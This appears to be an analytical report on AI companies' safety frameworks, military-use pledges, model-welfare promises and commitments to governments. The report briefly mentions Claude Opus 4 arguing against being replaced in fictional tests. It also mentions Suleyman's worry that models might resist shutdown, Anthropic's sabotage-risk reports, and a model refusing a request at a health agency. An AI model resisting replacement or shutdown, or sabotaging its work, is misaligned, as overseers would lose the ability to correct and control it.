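| Risk reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months | Widened |
| Models used only inside the company | No regular public risk report | Covered if they add significant risk | Widened |
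| External review | Outside experts gave input | Public review required in some cases | Widened |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required above a threshold | Promised whatever rivals do | Held |
| Pause commitment | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Delay only under conditions that depend on rivals | Shrank |
| Security against attacks by states | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry | Shrank |

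Anthropic must get an external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed so much from the public version that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. Version 3.2 of the framework, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request a review and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers.

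A model counts as highly capable only if it dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 2 set a lower threshold. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be sure. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

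Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models and continued to address the subject, but it no longer faced an obligation that had been close to taking effect. The remaining threshold is higher. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI could reach it either by doubling the overall pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two otherwise would, or by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

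The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping data for longer or shorter periods could improve its safeguards. These were among the easier goals, since starting a project is much easier than succeeding at it. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, but this statement doesn't require it to pause.

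### How the escape clause grew

Version 1 already contained a very narrow escape clause. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how it changed. Originally, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would first consult government authorities.

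Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards because of an ordinary competitor. It could do so if another company had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

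Suppose a rival releases a model with weak filters that can help people make biological weapons. The rival is careless but not malicious, and no catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic would have had to keep its safeguards under version 1 but could have weakened them under version 2.

People who read the 2023 text as a nearly firm commitment were right, but an important change in October 2024 made that reading out of date. The change was easy to miss because Anthropic did not include it in its log of the most notable changes in version 2.0.

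Williams and Freund explain that before Version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Under Version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic must still delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has not yet matched its competitors' safeguards but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk.

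Both duties depend on knowing what competitors are building and how well they protect it, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know. A single careless rival would also be enough to release Anthropic from the second duty. In a third situation, where a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it but doesn't promise any delay.

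### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic thinks part of the plan worked. To meet ASL-3, it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and found it could run them at reasonable cost. It also credits the policy with encouraging other companies to write frameworks and with influencing laws that now require them.

Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would produce agreement about danger, but they did not. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is clearly low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic therefore applied its safeguards as a precaution but had a weak case for asking everyone else to do the same.

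Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the higher safety levels looked impossible for the company to reach alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has a large personal stake in Anthropic, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him. He thinks a company should promise things that are ambitious but achievable. The promise to make the filters hard to defeat met that test, and it got many busy teams to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. The promise to protect the weights against states gave staff little practical guidance, because keeping it might have required a pause of several years.

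Karnofsky also thinks a pause by one company could backfire. Politicians might dismiss Anthropic as alarmist, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in the future, but he doubts that anyone can describe the right circumstances for one well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

His account of the filters is plausible and fits the foot-in-the-door research on individuals. His claim that governments would ignore a long pause is an untested forecast, because no leading company has tried one.

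### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it did. His best evidence is what Anthropic's employees had told people. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, once rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause, and quoted the passage in which Anthropic "commit[s] to pause". Oliver Habryka, who runs a non-profit that serves the AI safety community, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't give in to temptation later.

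Hubinger has since replied that he was explaining where the policy set its limits and never promised that they would not change. The policy did allow revisions from the start, but a reader who is told off for doubting a commitment will reasonably conclude that the company means to keep it.

Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for having made the promise. Mowshowitz adds that some people relied partly on such assurances when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and that the company did little to correct them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, says he doesn't feel betrayed, because he never believed the policy would bind anyone.

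The charge seems fair if "promise" has its ordinary meaning. Anthropic published a commitment, senior staff defended it as clear, and the company withdrew it before having to act on it. Anthropic justifies its revisions with the phrase "living document", which covers new tests and better definitions more naturally than the removal of the central clause. However, withdrawing a commitment openly and early is much less serious than secretly releasing a model in breach of it, which the critics do not accuse Anthropic of doing here.

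thezvi also predicted that Anthropic would now find a reason to go ahead however high the risk, and promised to admit his mistake publicly if it ever paused for long at real cost. The six-week training delay in November counts somewhat against his prediction. Six weeks is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought the strictest security might take, though, and Anthropic chose the delay without a rule that required it.

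Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), disliked the rewrite at first but later became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They prefer an open withdrawal, partly because a company that expects to use an escape clause has a reason to play down how much risk it is adding.

They value the new reports, especially for models that the public can't use. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own work and decides what to leave out. They suggest that, whatever its rivals did, it could have promised minimum spending or staffing for safety, or required its board to approve the most capable models. They also point out that if the obstacle is a lack of collective action, Anthropic's reasoning implies that it should campaign harder for regulation.

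### The clauses at other companies

Six of the 13 organisations with frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to how much risk their models added compared with competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. Microsoft and Amazon did so only loosely, by comparing a model with other available tools. Anthropic's three main American competitors at that time had more specific clauses.

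| Company | First framework | When competitors entered the text | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | April 2025 | Adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025, revised in September 2025 | Lower its security if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | From the start | Treat a model as critical only if a threat would not occur without that particular model |

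OpenAI's clause had the most conditions. The company had to rigorously confirm what the rival had done, judge that a change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It also had to stay more protective than the rival and publish evidence that it was.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its safety framework to state more openly that its adoption of safeguards depended on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September, but still described some measures as worthwhile only if the whole industry adopted them.

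Under Meta's definition, a model does not count as critical if a rival already offers one that makes the same attack possible. The obligation then never arises, so Meta had little need for an escape clause. It isn't clear how strictly Meta applies this definition.

These clauses have a reasonable basis, because strict filters on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. But Williams and colleagues argue that a company can seldom be sure of this, because it would have to know that the rival's model was as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would make no difference. Attackers may not know which model is easiest to misuse, and they may do more damage with two models than with one.

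The argument is even weaker for accidents, because each careless company adds its own risk to the total. Williams and colleagues note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety rules by pointing out that another airline had more crashes.

Small changes can also add up. If ten companies revise their safeguards in turn, and each accepts 5% more risk than the one before it, the tenth accepts 63% more risk than the starting level. OpenAI's requirement to remain stricter than its rival would prevent this, because no company that followed it could become the least strict. A careful company could still loosen its safeguards most of the way to a careless rival's level.

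On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached "Critical", a capability level in its framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

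OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among them. The company declared the threshold crossed even though this made the launch more demanding, and it acted on the "then" half of its commitment. The episode is evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have held the model back if the protections had not been ready, because OpenAI itself decided they were ready.

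### Was there a race to the top?

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI did so by the end of 2023, but Google DeepMind took eight months. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks a year after Anthropic's, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 by November 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the deadline in a pledge they had made to governments at a summit in Seoul.

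Imitation therefore seems a fair explanation for the earliest frameworks, but government pressure better explains most of the later ones. Anthropic still deserves some credit for the later frameworks because it had shown governments what to ask for. Competition for recruits, which is central to Amodei's argument, can't easily explain why three large companies published frameworks in the same month.

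The spread of frameworks also had a downside for safety. By spring 2025, an escape clause was standard in the leading companies' frameworks. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added a competitor clause in February 2025, and OpenAI did the same in April. No one has shown that the other two copied Anthropic, and all three faced the same competitive pressure.

### What outside graders found

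*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives reasons and suggestions with each score. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

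| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The first row is the most useful for critics, because its gap is 55 points and closing it requires no scientific discovery. A company can appoint a senior risk officer or set up an internal audit team now. Yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. In the last row, a company that copied all the others' best ideas would still score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well.

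The low scores need context, because aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from and one of the paper's authors helped design the scoring method. The study also measured whether a commitment appeared in a document, not whether the company carried it out. But Stelling and colleagues have good evidence for their complaint about vague language. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing, so an outsider would struggle to show that they had broken their word. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic's score of 34% is for a policy that still contained the pause commitment.

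The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers companies' practices as well as their documents. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public material and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weigh as they liked.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Planning for the most extreme risks | Average score (out of 4.3) |
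|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | C− | F | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the nine, a C+. The index gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another, so the average scores are more informative than the letter grades.

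Anthropic therefore ranked first for its framework even after dropping its pause commitment. The graders still harshly criticised the change, and one thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for similar retreats. They also noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and that outsiders cannot tell which of Google DeepMind's internal bodies could block a release that its executives want.

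One of the index's 37 indicators reflects the institute's own stance, because companies score higher on it if they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. A company that manages its risks well but opposes a prohibition could lose marks for its opinion, though one indicator can't explain Anthropic's lead or Mistral's last place. The index is also only partly independent of Stelling and colleagues' results for frameworks, because both use indicators from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling's team worked.

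### A ratchet in form, a retreat in substance?

The frameworks have grown in coverage and require companies to publish more. Some of this is becoming hard to reverse, since several laws now require large developers to have a framework. But all four companies that made the most demanding promise, to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, have weakened it.

Companies have weakened what they must do about future, more dangerous models, but "retreat in substance" overstates the change in their current practice. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and now promises them whatever its rivals do, and OpenAI strengthened its protections when Astra crossed a threshold. The loss is still serious because future models were the main reason for having if-then commitments.

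Another reading is that the early promises were too broad to keep. Anthropic's first policy combined a narrow commitment, ASL-3, with a very broad one, to pause for as long as necessary at any future level of danger, in almost any competitive situation. If breadth was the problem, Anthropic would have kept the parts it had defined and could carry out alone, and dropped the parts it had left undefined or that depended on others. It largely did so. On this reading, the policy is poor evidence against starting with narrow commitments, because its narrow part survived.

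However, Anthropic also changed some narrow, well-defined rules just as they were about to matter. It relaxed the security standard eight days before applying it, and it removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work when the company could barely rule out that a model had reached that threshold. Neither change can be explained by the rule being too broad. Anthropic gave a technical reason for the first change, and its sabotage reports partly replaced the threshold, so neither change proves bad faith. But they suggest that a company that can edit its own promise will be tempted to do so when keeping it becomes burdensome.

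Anthropic's pause commitment was probably too broad to keep, but the company narrowed it further than that problem required. It could have promised something smaller, such as a fixed delay for outside review before releasing a model above a certain threshold. Instead, it kept a duty to delay only where it has strong evidence about its competitors.

The idea of a pause has moved from company policies to proposals for the whole industry. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would pause only if several leading companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. None has offered to stop first, or defined what would start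 a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

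## AI companies' pledges on military use and on the treatment of their models

Google, OpenAI and Meta have all dropped or loosened their promises about military use, as the Future of Life Institute's index also records. They did so even though such promises should be easier to keep than a pause commitment. A company can turn down a weapons contract without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and it usually loses only that business.

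In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract. It also promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement from the privacy group EPIC. Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in other areas.

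In February 2025 Google removed the passage, headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Its spokesperson responded to questions by sharing a blog post about why democracies should lead in AI development, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Google that the post barely mentioned the change.

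Google's new principles promise "due diligence" to align with, among other things, widely accepted principles of human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Critics could have proved a breach of the earlier pledge by finding a weapon Google had built, but proving that its due diligence was inadequate is much harder.

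OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity research for the Pentagon. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models, whose terms had forbidden military use, to American defence agencies and their contractors.

OpenAI's explanation points to a weakness of broad bans. A ban on all military use also rules out work that few people object to, such as fixing security flaws in widely used software. A company that wants military business can cite that work as its reason for dropping the whole ban.

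### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic started with more permissive rules. American intelligence and defence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the last two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

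Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance are both narrow. Amodei explained them in a public statement on 26 February 2026, which Jacobine (2026) reposted as *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The weapons limit covers only systems that select and attack targets with no human involved, and Amodei wrote that even these "may prove critical" to national defence one day. He objected mainly that today's AI is too unreliable. A commenter on the repost pointed out that this limit could therefore end once Anthropic thinks the technology is good enough. The surveillance limit is more a matter of principle, but it protects only people in the United States. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic thinks mass surveillance of everyone else is fine.

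According to DW, the Pentagon said it had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. But Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this even if the Pentagon didn't call it mass surveillance.

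The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected to a supplier having any veto over the military. The Pentagon offered a compromise, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the compromise's wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

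The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. She struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

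In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. Lin had found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. But a model can still refuse a request on its own, as a commercial version of Claude did at a federal health agency in 2025. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

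### What the refusal cost

On 5 March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Four days later, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Both statements could be true, because a customer might leave out of caution even if the law allowed it to stay. But Anthropic also wanted the first to reassure customers and the second to persuade a judge that it was suffering serious harm.

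The specific losses were smaller. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that one partner switched to a rival's model, which removed more than $100 million in expected revenue. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another halved a $10 million contract. Anthropic had won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

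Even so, Anthropic's sales were rising fast when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the whole Pentagon agreement was worth less than 0.2% of that. By September Anthropic was saying the designation had cost it billions in lost business, which is possible even for a growing company but hard to verify. Its filing also warned investors of "political backlash" over its views on safety, as reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

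Anthropic was able to withstand the consequences, but nobody knew that in February. If the order to contractors had stood, large technology companies that sell to the military would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance also faced political attacks over a promise, and many left, but Anthropic kept its two limits under a much more direct threat.

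### Did the limits hold because they allow so much?

Before the Pentagon's demand, Anthropic's two limits cost the company very little, because it could still sell the military nearly everything the military wanted. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the limits had not slowed the military's use of Claude. OpenAI's general ban and Google's list excluded far more business, and both companies abandoned them without any public threat like the Pentagon's.

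That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also kept the limits after they became expensive. Rhetorical entrapment is another possible reason. In January, Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against these uses, and the company told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Anthropic's staff, recruits and customers would have noticed if it had given in a few weeks later. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

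The comparison moderately supports narrow limits over broad bans. Google's promise lasted more than six and a half years, whereas Anthropic's limits have applied to military customers for only about two. The companies also differ in ways unrelated to the wording of their promises. Anthropic's leaders might have defended a broader ban just as stubbornly, though their willingness to drop most of the other restrictions suggests otherwise.

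A narrow limit also prevents less. Google's withdrawal did not end Project Maven, and the data company Palantir now supplies the military with a system called Maven. In the war on Iran that began the day after Hegseth's deadline, that system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

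The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. If a human did approve the target, the strike was within Anthropic's limits, however much that person relied on the software. Anthropic also can't directly check whether the military follows its limits, because they exist only in a contract and the company can't see what the military asks Claude to do.

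### Promises to the models themselves

Anthropic has also made promises about how it and its customers treat Claude. A being has *moral status* if its interests matter for their own sake. Most people think that hens have moral status, and many philosophers would say this is because hens can suffer.

Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI model can suffer. Models learn from human writing about feelings, so a model could describe distress convincingly without feeling any. A model's denial that it has feelings is no better as evidence, because its developer may have trained it to say that. Ignoring the suffering of models that can suffer could cause harm on a huge scale, since a company may run a great many copies at once, while protecting models that can't suffer wastes effort and restricts people for no benefit.

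Anthropic says it is uncertain, and has taken a series of small steps. In August 2025 it let two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end abusive conversations because Claude had shown "apparent distress" in them, according to Roth's *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*. The models may do this only as a last resort, after refusing and trying to change the subject. *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025) explains that the user can start a new chat straight away.

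In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls keeping the weights a "small and low-cost first step". That seems accurate, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Protecting the files from theft costs more, but Anthropic already has to do that for its current models.

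Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, although running an old model for customers is much more expensive than storing it. When the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, the company suggested a blog and agreed to publish the model's weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the company to doing the same for other models.

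On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective from 12 November. The ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, research and dark themes in fiction, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). Anthropic can enforce it with the same warnings, suspensions and bans it uses for the rest of its usage policy. It banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the first half of 2026.

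The costs below are estimates based on what each step involves.

| Step | Main cost to Anthropic | What it binds Anthropic to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ending abusive conversations, August 2025 | Very little | Nothing lasting, since it can remove the feature |
| Keeping weights and interviewing models, November 2025 | Secure storage and staff time | Keep the files and record preferences |
| Keeping Opus 3 available, early 2026 | Computing power for one old model | Nothing for other models |
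| Ban on cruelty, October 2026 | Enforcement and perhaps a few customers | Nothing, since the rule is for users |

The measures clearly cover more than they once did, but they are no more binding. The promise about weights is the strongest because it covers every released model and has no escape clause, yet no outsider can enforce it. The newest measure restricts users, not the company, though the company's own training and testing probably affect its models far more than a few cruel users do.

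### Could kindness make models harder to control?

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that he has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models will be very hard to control if their developers tell them in training that their welfare matters. Such a model might resist being switched off.

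Anthropic had made nearly the opposite argument a year earlier. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes models will have less reason to resist retirement if they know the company will keep their weights and ask for their views.

Researchers could test who is right by training otherwise identical models with and without such assurances and comparing how they respond to a threatened shutdown. Until someone does, Suleyman's warning is a stronger objection to teaching models that they have interests than to storing their files. It is also a weak objection to the ban on cruelty, unless models learn from the ban that they are victims. Suleyman is more confident that models can't suffer than the evidence allows.

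Other companies do not seem to have been quick to copy Anthropic. In November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that its steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, and Suleyman's position suggests that Microsoft is unlikely to follow soon. Promises about models may therefore have grown because of who runs Anthropic rather than because such promises tend to grow.

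Anthropic's record is a better comparison, because the same leaders made all of its promises. They withdrew the pause commitment, which depended heavily on what rivals did. They kept two military limits that they could honour alone, although this did the company serious but survivable harm. They also added to their promises about models while each addition placed little burden on the company. These three cases from one company suggest, but can't establish, that a promise is more likely to last if the company can keep it without its rivals' help.

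Nothing like the Pentagon's ultimatum has yet tested the promises about models. Such a test could come if a popular model's retirement interview included a request to stay available to everyone. Anthropic has not promised to grant such a request, and it says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

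## AI companies' promises to governments, and the laws that followed

A government can do more with a company's promise than a campaigner can, because officials can demand proof that the company is keeping it and legislators can turn it into law. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

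The companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangers before release (*red-teaming*), to share information about risks, to protect model weights and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, to publish what their models can and can't do, to research risks to society, and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

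The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with weaker models could have signed it and had almost no obligations. In September the White House changed the commitments for new signatories to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

### What the signatories could show

The White House set up no way to monitor progress, so Wang and colleagues checked what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 against their 30 yes-or-no indicators. The companies met about 52% of the indicators on average, and scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

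| What the indicator asked for | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reports on what their models can do | 16 |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Use of a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-teaming for every kind of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
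| Safety teams with real resources or authority | 2 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps to sell them. Joining a forum was easy too, because all 16 belonged to a consortium that the government had set up. Far fewer could show that they had handed over information or given anyone inside the company the power to obstruct its plans.

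The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, with an average of 92%. Many got full marks because they made no such models, but the eight that did still averaged 84%. Six of those eight help to run an industry group that writes a shared technical standard for labels, so they had a solution ready to use.

The signatories did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met only two of the three indicators. Some of the low scores mean little because they belong to companies that hardly develop models of their own. Wang and colleagues recommend different commitments for companies that do different things.

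### Did signing early make a difference?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%. The eight that signed in September averaged about 43%, based on their individual scores. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early group's business.

Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%, the same as Adobe and Palantir, which signed in September. The other six July signatories averaged 74%, and they were the only signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. The scores therefore can't separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being a large, closely watched developer with staff to write safety documents. Inflection's result shows that signing early did not guarantee a high score, but it is weak evidence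 about the effect of signing early because the company had lost most of its employees to Microsoft in early 2024.

### What a score for disclosure can miss

The scores leave out anything a company did in private, although only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. They can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

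Vague wording made some judgments hard. Two researchers scored every company separately and at first agreed on 363 of 480 judgments, about 76%. One example is the promise on *bug bounties*, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points for bounties. OpenAI may have changed the programme in the meantime, or the two sets of reviewers may have interpreted the promise differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied.

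Published documents also don't show how well a company did the work. OpenAI met all three indicators on red-teaming, but a whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a narrower and stricter promise at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. The signatories included firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

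Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

| When the company published a framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
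| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Around the February 2025 deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (draft only) |
| Not by then | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

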